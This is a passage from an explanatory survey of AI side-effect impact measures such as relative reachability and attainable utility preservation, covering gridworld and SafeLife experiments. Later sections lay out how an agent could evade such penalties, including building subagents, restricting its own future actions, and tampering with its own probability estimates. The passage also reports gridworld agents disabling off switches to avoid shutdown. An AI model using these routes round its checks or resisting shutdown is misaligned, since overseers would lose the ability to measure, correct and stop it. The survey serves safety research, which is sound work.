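The current state is *s*, the baseline state is *s′*, and the sum runs over all *n* possible states *x*. Taking the maximum with 0 means that only losses count, so an agent can't make up for cutting off one state by making another easier to reach.

In a simple example with two squares, a robot stands on the left square, next to a vase. At each step it can move to the other square, smash the vase without moving, or do nothing. There are four possible states, because the robot can be on the left or the right and the vase can be intact or broken. With a γ of 0.9, the reachabilities are as follows.

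| State to reach | After doing nothing | After moving right | After smashing the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot left, vase intact | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Robot right, vase intact | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Robot left, vase broken | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Robot right, vase broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Moving right makes two of the states slightly harder to reach, by 0.1 and 0.09. The penalty is their sum divided by four, or 0.0475. Smashing the vase makes two states permanently unreachable, with losses of 1 and 0.9, so the penalty is 0.475. The irreversible action therefore has ten times the penalty of the reversible one. If γ is 1, moving has no penalty, because the robot can always walk back, and smashing the vase has a penalty of 0.5.

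The relative reachability penalty also increases with the amount of damage, though not in proportion to it. Suppose that γ is 1 and the room contains ten vases. Smashing the first rules out half of all possible states, smashing the second rules out half of those that remain, and so on. The first vase adds 0.5 to the penalty and the second adds 0.25, but the tenth adds less than 0.001, so a robot that has smashed nine vases has almost no reason to spare the last one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people care about, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback, but they didn't test this.

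Simply counting the agent's options would be worse. A measure called *empowerment* tracks how much control an agent's actions give it over the future. An agent that destroyed one object and replaced it with another might have as much control as before, so a penalty on lost empowerment could miss the damage. Relative reachability would detect it because it checks each state separately.

### A box in a corner

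The 2018 paper tested these measures in *gridworlds*, which are simple simulated worlds made of squares. In one of them, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal worth 50 points, and the agent loses a point for each move. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it can't be moved again. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can still move it later.

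Neither route is perfectly reversible. If the agent pushes the box to the right and then back, the agent ends up on the wrong side of the box and can't restore the exact starting arrangement. The simple penalty was therefore at its maximum on both routes, so the agent took the short one and wedged the box in the corner, as an agent with no penalty did. This happened with all three baselines. Agents using relative reachability almost always took the longer route, because a box in a corner rules out far more future states than a box that has moved one square.

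For each measure, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that did best on a hidden score that recorded whether the agent had behaved safely. Real designers wouldn't have such a score. The experiment therefore shows that a suitable weight exists for relative reachability and that none of those tried worked for the simpler penalty, but not that designers could find the right weight without already knowing what counts as a side effect.

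### Measuring how well an agent could pursue other goals

Reaching a state is only one kind of goal. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the list of states with a list of auxiliary rewards, which are reward functions the agent could have pursued but doesn't. It penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue these rewards.

The measurement uses *Q-values*, a standard tool in reinforcement learning. The Q-value of an action is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action and acts as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives one point for every step spent on a blue square, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. Standing on the square for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the agent is two steps away, the Q-value of stepping towards the square is 0.9² × 10, or 8.1. The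 Q-value of waiting is 7.29, because waiting delays every reward by a step.

If Q_i is the Q-value for the *i*-th auxiliary reward and ∅ stands for doing nothing, the penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

The agent then receives

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s), where Scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

R is the reward for the task and λ is the penalty weight. Dividing by the scale turns the penalty into a fraction of everything the agent could have achieved by other means, so multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by a thousand doesn't change the penalty. The baseline is stepwise inaction.

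Suppose a factory robot has to fetch a tool, and its designers chose three auxiliary rewards: keeping the floor clean, making widgets, and standing by the window. Suppose also that λ is 1 and that the rewards' Q-values for doing nothing are 10, 8 and 2, which add up to a scale of 20.

| Action | Task reward | Clean floor | Widgets | Window | Penalty ÷ scale | Score | Score if only losses count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
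| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk round the paint | 0.9 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Knock the paint over | 1 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Disable the off switch, then fetch the tool | 1 | 15 | 12 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Without a penalty, the robot would have no reason to walk round the paint, because both of the other plans earn slightly more. With AUP, walking round the paint is the best choice. AUP penalizes spilling the paint because it makes one of the auxiliary goals much harder to achieve, so nobody has to tell the robot that spilling paint is bad in itself.

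Relative reachability is close to a special case of AUP, as Krakovna and colleagues explain. If each state has its own auxiliary reward, which gives a point for reaching that state, then the Q-values measure how reachable the states are. The remaining difference is that relative reachability normally penalizes only losses, whereas AUP also penalizes gains.

### Why becoming more capable costs the agent something

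Designers would be happy for an agent to become better at the goal they really had in mind, but the last row of the table shows what can happen if gains are not penalised. If people might switch the robot off, disabling the switch makes it better able to keep the floor clean, make widgets and stand by the window. A measure that counts only losses gives this plan no penalty, and the robot chooses it.

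Turner and colleagues distinguish the agent's ability to pursue the correct goal from the designers' ability to give it that goal. A robot that hides in the factory to avoid being shut down might still be capable of doing what its designers want, but they can no longer tell it what that is. Avoiding shutdown also raises nearly all of the agent's Q-values, so a penalty on increases in those values discourages it without a special rule about off switches.

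The 2018 reachability paper includes some evidence for this. Krakovna and colleagues tested the measures in a gridworld where the agent could disable an off switch to finish its task. They compared versions that counted only losses with versions that also counted gains. When the baseline was inaction from the start, only the agents that ignored gains disabled the switch.

However, people often want an agent to make new things possible, by repairing a bridge or inventing a tool, and a penalty on gains discourages such work. Krakovna and colleagues consider this a disadvantage. AUP can't distinguish an ability that the agent gains in a way that harms people from one that everybody welcomes.

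### Why random goals can be enough

A surprising claim about AUP is that the auxiliary rewards can be random. Turner and colleagues gave each state a random value between 0 and 1 in most of their experiments, so the rewards contained no information about side effects or anything else people care about.

They argue that the ability to achieve one goal is usually linked to the ability to achieve others. Somebody who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly, even though the two have nothing to do with each other. If this is true in general, a major change to the world will affect how well a large share of possible goals can be achieved, and a small random sample of goals will probably include some of those affected.

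The world with one vase gives a rough estimate of how often damage makes a random goal harder to achieve. Suppose a random goal assigns a value to each of the four states, and a patient agent would go to the most valuable one and stay there. The vase is intact in that state half the time, so breaking it makes half of all random goals harder to achieve. The chance that it makes none of five random goals harder to achieve is only 1 in 32. Moving to the other square barely affects any goal, because the agent can go back.

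These odds don't get worse in a bigger world, since breaking a vase rules out half of the possible arrangements however many other objects there are. But the loss shrinks. With four states, the best value the agent can get falls from 0.8 to 0.67 on average when the vase breaks. With a million states, the best of the remaining half million is almost as good as the best of the full million, at least if the agent can travel freely between them. Completely random goals are therefore more promising in toy worlds than in large ones.

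### Five small worlds

*Conservative Agency* tested AUP in five gridworlds, each with one side effect or bad incentive to avoid:

- A crate blocks the way to the goal, and the short route wedges it in a corner.
- A person paces back and forth across the shortest path, and the agent can bump into them.
- Somebody will switch the agent off after two steps unless it disables the off switch.
- As in the 2018 test, the agent should save a vase from a conveyor belt and not put it back.
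- A pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should let it arrive.

The agent earned 1 point for completing the task. If it caused the side effect, the experimenters subtracted 2 points from a score that the agent never saw. The agents used 30 random auxiliary rewards and a λ of 0.67. They explored at random for 4,000 episodes to learn the Q-values, then mostly followed their own best estimates for another 2,000.

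| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Relative reachability | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| AUP, with forecasts | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, no forecasts | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, only losses count | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
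| AUP, starting-state baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| AUP, baseline of inaction from the start | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The agent without a penalty went straight for the goal, pushing the crate into the corner and bumping into the person. It also disabled the off switch. The full version of AUP did none of these things. In the off-switch world, an agent passed if it was switched off before finishing the task, because it could finish only by disabling the switch.

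The off-switch test also shows why AUP needs forecasts. Without them, AUP compares disabling the switch now with doing nothing for one step and then pursuing each auxiliary goal as well as possible. After that step, the best way to pursue almost any goal is to disable the switch, so the comparison is between disabling it now and disabling it a moment later. For an auxiliary reward that gives one point for every step the agent is running, discounted by a factor of 0.996 per step, the penalty is 1. It would be 250 if the comparison were with actually being switched off. The successful version forecasts several steps ahead, by which point the agent has either escaped shutdown or not.

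The full version of AUP made these forecasts using a perfect model of the gridworld, but no agent in the real world has a perfect model of its environment. The version that learned entirely from experience passed four of the five tests and failed the one most relevant to human control.

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the same baseline as AUP and counted gains, so they don't think the table proves AUP is better. But AUP needs far less computation. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, which means a million comparisons in a world with a thousand states. AUP only has to learn one set of Q-values for each auxiliary reward, and five random rewards were enough in the crate world.

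The choice of λ still mattered. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary Q-value to zero, so the penalty equalled the scale and the agent received 1 − λ. With a λ of 0.67, finishing was worth 0.33 points, and with a λ above 1, the agent never finished. If λ was too small, the agent wedged the crate in the corner. In these worlds, gradually lowering λ from a high value would have worked. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the Q-values with other kinds of score and adjusts λ while the system runs.

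Barnett (2019), in *Understanding Recent Impact Measures*, wasn't sure that results in such gridworlds meant much, and found the intuitive arguments for the measures more persuasive. The doubt seems fair, because the designers of a test world with a few dozen states and a single side effect know in advance what should go wrong. A gridworld can reveal that a measure creates a bad incentive, as it did for several of the agents in the table, but passing the test is much weaker evidence that the measure is safe.

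### Rewarding an agent for what it could do next

Both measures began as plausible formulas that happened to work. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues tried to derive a measure from the simpler idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. They therefore treated the current task as the first of two. The second task is unknown and starts from the state in which the first one leaves the world.

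In their method, each possible future task consists of reaching one particular state. The agent receives a bonus for being able to complete these tasks:

bonus(s) = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × V_i(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is *i*, and all tasks are equally likely. V_i(s) is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent would need to complete task *i* from state *s*. The weight β sets how much future tasks matter compared with the current one. D is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that, as if each earlier step had a small chance of being the last.

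To remove the incentive to interfere with the sushi, the method compares the agent with an imaginary second agent that has done nothing so far. Both set off towards the same future goal, and the bonus depends on when the slower one arrives. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the inactive agent would need three steps. If the real agent needs five, it gets 0.9⁵, or 0.59, instead of the 0.73 it would have got by taking three. If it needs only two, it still gets 0.73, because the inactive agent takes three.

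The shortfall in the first case is 0.14, the same as the loss that relative reachability measures for that state. Krakovna and colleagues proved that the two methods create the same incentives when chance plays no part. This gives relative reachability a better justification, but it also means the new method has the same weaknesses. In particular, it doesn't penalise an agent for becoming more capable, so it should give no protection against an agent that disables its off switch.

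The experiments compared this method with a bonus for being able to return to the start. They included the box world and a new set of puzzles based on the video game Sokoban, in which an agent collects two or three coins and has to get past the same number of boxes. The coins disappear when the agent takes them, so completing the task always changes something permanently. The numbers below are average side effects per episode.

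| Agent | Vase in the way | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bonus for being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact calculation | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, estimated by a neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The return bonus worked when the agent only had to walk around a vase. It did not help in the coin puzzles, because taking the first coin forfeited the bonus, and the agent then had no reason to avoid pushing boxes against the walls. The agent with the future-task bonus went around the boxes because some possible later tasks involved moving them.

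This experiment also avoided a weakness of the 2018 tests, because Krakovna and colleagues chose β without needing to know what the side effects were. They used the highest β that still let the agent complete its current task, and with the neural network they accepted 90% of the full reward as completion. The last column shows how quickly the exact method becomes impractical, since it couldn't handle a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. The neural network could, but its agent still caused about a third as many side effects as an agent with no bonus.

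### SafeLife

SafeLife, a set of games based on the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, provided a harder test. In Conway's game, each square of a grid is alive or dead, and at each step it stays the same or changes depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. Small disturbances can spread and destroy large patterns. SafeLife adds an agent that can walk around, create living cells and destroy them. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), the paper that introduced the games, concluded that relative reachability and AUP both needed more research before anyone could use them in worlds this large and changeable.

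A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. The SafeLife worlds had billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds. The agent earned points for building grey patterns in marked areas in three of the tasks, and for removing red cells in the fourth. The worlds also contained green patterns, which had no effect on the reward. They scored side effects as the earth mover's distance between the green cells at the end and the green cells as they would have been if the agent had done nothing. Disturbing one green pattern typically added about 4 to this side-effect score.

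Completely random rewards wouldn't work here, because an agent would take far too long to learn their Q-values. Instead, the agent moved at random for 100,000 steps while recording what it saw. A neural network then learned to compress each picture into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The number had no intended meaning, and the experimenters didn't specify which cells mattered. The agent spent the next million steps learning the Q-values for this reward. It spent the final 3.9 million learning the task with the AUP penalty, while the experimenters gradually raised λ from 0.001 to 0.1.

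"Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments" compared AUP with a standard learning method that had no penalty, and with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting condition. The second comparison makes this the most direct test of whether preserving options works better than preserving the state of the world.

| Task | Side effects with AUP, compared with no penalty | Reward with AUP, compared with no penalty | The state penalty, compared with AUP |
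|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher | Similar side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns while new cells keep appearing | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks, and in two of them the agent also earned more reward than it did without a penalty. Preserving the state was the safer choice in two of the tasks, but it always reduced the agent's reward. Under AUP, an agent that moves a crate out of its way and could easily move it back receives almost no penalty, whereas the state penalty applies for as long as the crate is out of place.

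The difference was clearest in the last task, where devices in the world produced new yellow cells at random. The agent with the state penalty wandered erratically and usually achieved nothing, while the agent with AUP did its task and disturbed fewer than half as many green cells as the agent with no penalty.

This is good evidence for AUP in changing worlds, but weaker evidence that options are the right thing to measure. The state penalty compared the world with its starting condition, so the agent was also penalized for yellow cells it had nothing to do with. AUP compared acting with doing nothing at each step. Because the two methods differed in both baseline and measure, a state penalty with a better baseline might have done much better. In the three tasks without these devices, the state penalty had an unfair advantage because it closely resembled the hidden score.

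In the gridworlds, adding auxiliary rewards made AUP safer, but in SafeLife, agents with four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than agents with one. Turner and colleagues suspected that one was enough because destroying a pattern makes most goals harder to achieve, but they couldn't explain why more should be harmful, or why the penalty sometimes helped the agent learn its task. If they raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

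In the main comparison, the agents were tested in the same eight worlds per task that they had trained on. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training worlds, though even the worst AUP setting caused fewer than training without a penalty. Turner and colleagues also noted that an agent's distant effects might not show up in its own Q-values. An agent that destroys a pattern in SafeLife usually loses something it could have used, but an AI that ruined a lake on another continent might not.

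Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes the behaviour in both the gridworlds and SafeLife as conservative and option-preserving. The options were always the agent's own. This hardly matters in a game with only one player, because the designers can still get the agent to do anything it is still able to do.

### Turner's change of mind

Turner's first version of AUP, from 2018, was more ambitious than the one used in the experiments. As Barnett explains, its auxiliary set contained every utility function a computer could calculate, weighted by complexity. Turner used the impact of making one paperclip as the unit of measurement. Turner also listed many properties that an impact measure should have. Among other things, it should work with any goal and in any environment, not depend on human values, and penalise large and irreversible changes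 the most.

Turner abandoned much of this in a comment on Barnett's post, calling it a mistake to use all utility functions because this suggested that the aim was for the AI to remain *able* to do the right thing. Somebody who steals a television could easily give it back, but that doesn't mean the owner can make them. Turner also no longer wanted the list of properties to guide research. Turner thought it was better to look at how people correct an AI over several rounds, and to rule out two ways this can fail, which are that the AI makes what people want much harder to achieve or gains so much power that they can no longer correct it.

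Reframing Impact, the series of essays that followed, reduces the criteria to three: a measure should be easy to specify, give catastrophes a high impact, and give reasonable plans a low one. Turner also argues that the impact of an event depends primarily on how much it changes somebody's ability to get what they want, rather than on how much it changes the state of the world. Rearranging stars that nobody could ever reach would be an enormous physical change, but it would make no difference to anyone.

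That definition concerns people's abilities, but AUP measures the agent's. Turner connects the two by conjecturing that AIs with the wrong goals cause catastrophes mainly because they seek power. If this is right, an AI that gains little power will leave people able to pursue their own goals, whatever those goals are.

This led Turner to a different formula for superintelligent AIs. A clever enough agent might find a way to gain power while keeping its measured ability at some unrelated auxiliary goal constant, for example by building a subagent. Turner therefore proposed using the agent's own task as the only auxiliary reward, so that an AI that makes paperclips pays a penalty for becoming better able to make paperclips. Only gains count in this version:

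penalty = λ × max( E[V(s_a)] − E[V(s_∅)], 0 ) / ( V(s) − Q(s, ∅) )

V is the most task reward the agent could still collect from a given state, and s_a and s_∅ are the states that follow from acting and from doing nothing. The denominator is what the agent would give up by idling for one step. If the most ambitious action would raise V from 99 to 100, and the agent would give up 1 by idling, that action receives the full penalty λ. An action that raises V by only 0.5 receives half of it. This keeps the penalty from shrinking when an agent gains power in many small steps.

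Krakovna objected strongly to this version. Random rewards have some chance of covering what people care about, but designers don't trust the agent's own reward. She imagined an AI whose job is to design new viruses in a laboratory. Reading biology textbooks would make it better at the job, so this version would penalize it for reading them. If it let a virus escape and caused a pandemic, its ability to design viruses might not improve, so it would receive no penalty.

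She also pointed out that the new formula had been tested only in the off-switch gridworld, so the SafeLife results didn't show how well it worked. Turner agreed that it would do badly in SafeLife, where an agent can destroy every green pattern without gaining any power, and accepted that the equations didn't yet work as well as hoped. But Turner remained slightly more optimistic about this approach for superintelligent AIs, arguing that a sufficiently clever system would avoid breaking vases for as long as people had power over it.

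## Can an agent get round an impact penalty?

Relative reachability and AUP both measure what the agent itself could do. But an agent can also act through a subagent, such as a machine it has built or a person it has persuaded to help. If the subagent acts while the agent's own abilities stay the same, these measures may register no impact. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) works out which impact penalties a subagent would defeat.

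### A robot that builds another robot

Armstrong's example is a gridworld like the one he later used to show that agents may restrict themselves. The task is again to press a blue button, and the penalty depends on how well the robot *could* pursue an auxiliary reward for pressing a red one. Each reward is worth 1 and counts only the first time any robot steps on the button. If the robot is *d* steps from the red button, its ability to earn the auxiliary reward is

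V = γᵈ

The robot starts eight steps away, so V is 0.43 if γ is 0.9. It can assemble the three parts beside it into a second robot.

Under stepwise inaction, the penalty is the difference between V after the robot's action and V after one step of doing nothing. A robot that does nothing therefore never receives a penalty, whatever is happening around it. It only has to finish building the subagent without changing V:

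1. It assembles the subagent without legs. The quickest way to get the red button pressed is still for the robot to walk there, so V is the same whether the robot works or waits.
2. It programs the subagent to stay still for two turns and then do whatever the robot would like it to do.
3. It attaches the legs and switches the subagent on. Because of the two-turn delay, the subagent can't beat the robot to the red button or get in its way, so V still hasn't changed.

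The robot then stands still for ever. After two turns the subagent can go anywhere and do anything, and the penalty stays at zero.

For larger worlds, Armstrong suggests programming the subagent to watch the robot. If the robot sets off for the red button, the subagent helps or hinders it just enough to keep V at its old value. Otherwise the subagent does as it pleases. The robot never sets off, so this commitment never restricts the subagent. One reader thought the idea was circular, because the robot's best route depends on the subagent's behaviour, which depends in turn on whether the robot is taking its best route. Armstrong replied that the subagent needn't work this out, because the robot could wire it to get out of the way whenever the robot moved.

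Forecasts, which helped AUP pass the off-switch test, are only a partial defence. They compare V several steps later, assuming that the robot follows some fixed policy until then. If the robot actually does something else, the subagent can evade the penalty by behaving well only while the robot follows the assumed policy. This trick fails if the forecasts assume that the robot stands still, because that is what the robot is actually doing. The subagent then remains under some restrictions, much as it would with a baseline of inaction from the start.

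Walking past a red button is harmless, but Armstrong's *Appendix* (2020) describes a subagent that becomes powerful. The robot has to go down a long corridor to reach the blue button. Glowing squares along the corridor would let it teleport permanently, which represents great power. A robot can reach the red button only by teleporting, so V depends on the distance to the nearest glowing square. To keep V constant, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from a glowing square.

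The penalty has worked as intended so far. But if the robot can build a subagent, it builds one and stands still while the subagent walks to a glowing square and teleports to the blue button. The subagent could also promise to teleport to the red button whenever the robot asked, and then take the robot apart. The promise would keep V from falling, and the robot would never ask. Turner called this the main open challenge in impact measurement.

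### When standing still is not enough

A baseline of inaction from the start is harder to get round. Nothing in the first gridworld changes unless the robot acts, so V in the baseline stays at 0.43, and the robot can't remove a penalty just by standing still. How much a subagent helps then depends on whether the penalty is for gaining or losing ability.

A penalty for gains alone would be

D = max(0.9ᵈ − 0.9⁸, 0)

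The robot can avoid this penalty by staying at least eight steps from the red button. The short route to the blue button passes too close, so the robot has to take a winding 28-step corridor. With the discount, the reward is worth 0.9²⁸, or about 0.05. A subagent could take the short route in nine steps. If the robot needed five turns to build it, the reward would be worth 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.23. Building the subagent is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 turns.

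When the subagent passes next to the red button, it is one step away from pressing it. But V measures how soon the *robot* could get the button pressed, and the robot is still eight steps away. The robot avoids the penalty this way only if it gives up control of the subagent. If the robot could shout "go south!" and the subagent would obey, the robot could have the button pressed in one turn, and V would rise to 0.9.

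The penalty still discourages the subagent from earning the auxiliary reward, but no longer limits the ability to earn it. If the short route ran over the red button, for example, V would rise as the subagent approached, because the robot could get the button pressed just by waiting. The subagent can sometimes avoid even this restriction. Armstrong considers a red button that counts only if a robot stays on it for an odd number of turns. The subagent can cross it without a penalty by waiting one extra turn, but the robot can't, because V is calculated as if the robot would use its position to earn the auxiliary reward.

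A penalty for lost ability is much harder to get round. Suppose the robot is 15 steps from the red button and has to give its legs to the subagent, so it can no longer walk to the button. If the subagent doesn't press the button within 15 turns, the robot has lost ability, and the penalty applies. If the subagent does press it, nobody can earn that reward again, so V drops to zero and the penalty still applies. The robot can avoid the penalty only by keeping a subagent that would obey an order to press the button, in which case the two together have kept the ability.

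AUP penalises both gains and losses, so a subagent has to avoid both. Armstrong compares this to keeping little cash in his pocket while always carrying a bank card. In the most extreme version, the subagent has the original robot boxed up inside it. The subagent is committed to obeying the robot in circumstances that will never arise, and otherwise pursues the same goal with far fewer restrictions.

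Armstrong's conclusions for the three best-known measures are as follows.

| Measure | Can the agent build a subagent without a penalty? | Does this defeat the penalty under stepwise inaction? | Does it under inaction from the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| AUP | Probably | Yes | Mostly |

With inaction from the start as the baseline, the twenty billion questions still work because a change in air pressure or share prices counts the same whoever causes it. Relative reachability also works, because it penalises only losses. A subagent undermines AUP's extra protection, which came from penalising gains and discouraged agents from disabling their off switches. Even under relative reachability, as Naiff and Goel point out, a powerful enough agent can do a great deal of damage and still keep its options open,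 and a subagent can help it gain that power.

These are worked examples, not experiments with trained agents. Armstrong accepted that building the subagent was the easiest step to criticise, since a real agent might have many auxiliary rewards and would have to avoid disturbing any of them. He answered that he had found suitable programs himself and that a superintelligence would have far more options. It also wouldn't need a penalty of zero, only one lower than that of any other useful plan. This makes the problem plausible for very capable agents, but it doesn't show that they could always find such a plan.

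An agent can lower these penalties without a second robot, because they depend on what the agent could do later. It can restrict its own future actions, like the robot that disabled some of its movements. A subagent just lets the agent choose its restrictions more precisely. Naiff and Goel also see subagents as a symptom of a wider problem, since an agent could persuade a person to act for it instead of building anything.

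### Is a boulder a subagent?

The obvious fix is to count the subagent's abilities as the robot's own. A subagent standing next to the red button would then raise V to 0.9, and the penalty would apply. But the designers would need rules for what counts as a subagent and what the subagent could have done.

Armstrong points out that the subagent could be a brainless device that always goes straight ahead, or even a boulder. If a boulder rolls past the red button, it makes no sense to ask how soon it would have pressed the button if it had decided to go south, because its momentum makes that impossible. A subagent's program can make turning south just as impossible, so it is hard to explain why the designers should count turning south as an ability of the subagent but not of the boulder.

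Armstrong's *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015) lists other borderline cases: a corporation, an employee, a thousand pieces of code that occasionally communicate, and a pile of rocks with water running through it, which might be conceptual art or a slow computer. His best attempt at a definition was that subagents plan and react, so they would, for example, divert a meteor heading for the Earth. But an AI could get round this definition by programming its subagents not to give the reaction being tested for.

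Armstrong argued in *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016) that an imperfect definition gives an agent an excuse to build a subagent that gets around its limits. He also tried measuring how much information a subagent processes. Suppose a paperclip is behind one of a hundred doors, and opening one door seals the rest. A robot that picks a door at random finds the paperclip 1% of the time, while one that listens to an announcement of its location always finds it. The difference gives some indication of how much thinking the robot is doing, but Armstrong expected this approach to fail without some addition.

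Another option is to penalise progress towards the auxiliary goals no matter who makes it. A reader of Armstrong's 2020 analysis suggested achieving this by removing AUP's comparison with doing nothing, but saw that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming too good at those goals.

In 2015 Armstrong hoped that reduced impact would make it less important to define subagents, because it limits an AI's influence however the AI exerts it. With the right baseline, this is still true of his own measures, which track changes in the world, but not of AUP, which tracks changes in what the agent itself can achieve.

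### Using the task as its own yardstick

Turner replied to the subagent problem with the version of AUP that uses the task reward as its only auxiliary reward. Armstrong's robot could become much better at reaching the blue button while its measured ability to reach the red one stayed the same. That can't happen if the task reward and the auxiliary reward are for the same button.

The agent's real aim is the task reward minus a penalty, not the task reward alone. Turner argued that this doesn't create a new loophole, because in every state

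V_task(s) ≥ V_penalised(s)

The left side is the most task reward the agent could collect from state *s*, and the right side is the most it could collect after subtracting penalties. Subtracting a penalty can't increase the total, so if a subagent keeps the agent's ability to earn task reward at 10, its ability to earn penalised reward can't rise above 10 either. To become able to earn 1,000, the agent would have to increase its ability to earn task reward, which is what the penalty measures.

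This fixes the problem of unrelated auxiliary goals, and it also helped in a small test. In the off-switch gridworld, the new version disabled the switch only if the penalty weight λ was 0.125 or lower. The older version without forecasts disabled it at any λ up to 1.

Armstrong found a way round this version too, building on a problem another reader had noticed. The penalty still compares acting with pausing for one step. Pausing would normally delay the subagent by a turn, so continuing to build it would count as a gain. But the agent can program the subagent to hold the agent back for one turn if the subagent is ready on time, and to start work immediately if it is ready a turn late. The subagent then starts work on the same turn either way, so building has no measured advantage over pausing. Turner broadly agreed that agents could defeat AUP by restricting their own future actions. Turner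 didn't expect this problem to be fatal, because other objections to AUP had turned out to be fixable, but acknowledged that it had survived all the other changes, which suggested it was harder to fix.

The change also has a considerable drawback. It gives the agent no reason to avoid damage that doesn't affect its own task, which was the point of Krakovna's example of the escaped virus.

It is also unclear what it means to pursue a goal without becoming better able to achieve it. Turner imagined telling a factory manager to make plenty of paperclips this month but not to upgrade the machines or increase production capacity. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, make people work longer hours, or switch to a steel that caused fewer defects. He also asked how an AI could work towards curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it.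 Krakovna suspected that such an agent would either do nothing or maximise its reward, depending on λ. She suggested testing whether it could put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent five separate goals, one of which is an extension of AUP, and ranks the limits on impact above the task, so that no amount of task reward can justify breaking them. It also proves a bound on the probability of a safety violation, which holds even if the agent can create other agents and has learned its goals imperfectly. The ranking alone wouldn't stop Armstrong's robot, because its measured penalty is zero. The protection would have to come from the other goals or from an impact measure that the agent can't evade by using subagents.

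### Tampering with the calculation

An AI could also avoid the penalty more directly, by changing how it is calculated. Armstrong and Levinstein list this as a known problem with their proposal. The AI calculates the impact penalty *R* from its probability estimates, and an AI that can modify itself might change the part that produces them. If that part gave every event a probability of 0.5, both with and without the AI, there would be no difference between the two cases, and the penalty would be zero even if the AI took over the world.

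Whether the AI would benefit from corrupting its estimates depends on how the designers define *R*. Suppose it considers corrupting them and then taking over. This plan has a high penalty if *R* is the impact that the AI's *present* estimates predict, because they predict a takeover, but no penalty if *R* is whatever number a certain component will produce later. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want an abstract definition of the estimates, not one that amounts to "the output of that box over there", since the AI could alter the box. Even then, the AI might change how it processes information before the information reaches the protected part.

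An AI that wants to have little impact should also want its future versions to have little impact, so it might protect the impact calculation. Armstrong and Levinstein don't find this argument fully reassuring, because *R* isn't an ordinary utility function, and agents with other kinds of goals tend to change them if they can.

Naiff and Goel consider this problem as important as choosing a baseline or a measure, but found little research on it in 2023. They think an agent has even more reason to tamper with its model of the world than with its reward signal, because a false model could let it pursue its goals in the real world without a penalty. But accurate predictions are useful to the agent, so it would gain most by corrupting only the estimates used for the penalty.

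### Many small impacts

Armstrong and Levinstein also warn that many low-impact AIs could have a large combined impact. Suppose a thousand factories share a river, and each has an AI whose penalty lets it warm the water by a hundredth of a degree. Together they could warm the river by ten degrees.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they output. The AIs would then have no reason to plan together, but the factories would warm the river without any planning. Indifference also allows Alice and Bob to deflect an asteroid while each counts its own impact as small. Armstrong and Levinstein call the remedy a patch and would prefer a proof that no problems remain. They point out that people stop patching a design when they can't think of more reasons it is unsafe, which doesn't mean it is safe.

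## Can impact be defined without knowing what people value?

Closing these loopholes would be worthwhile if an impact penalty could make an AI safe without a theory of human values, which was its original appeal. Armstrong and Turner both try to avoid needing such a theory, Armstrong by using billions of variables and Turner by using random auxiliary rewards. Some researchers doubt that any impact measure can avoid it, however well its designers patch it.

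In 2018 Shah argued, in reply to the first version of AUP, that an impact measure can't be neutral about human values, prevent every catastrophe, and leave the AI able to do useful things all at once. For example, if the task is worth at most 1, a penalty of 2 on everything except doing nothing is neutral about human values and prevents every catastrophe, but the AI never acts. By Shah's count, this penalty met nearly all the conditions Turner had listed for a good impact measure.

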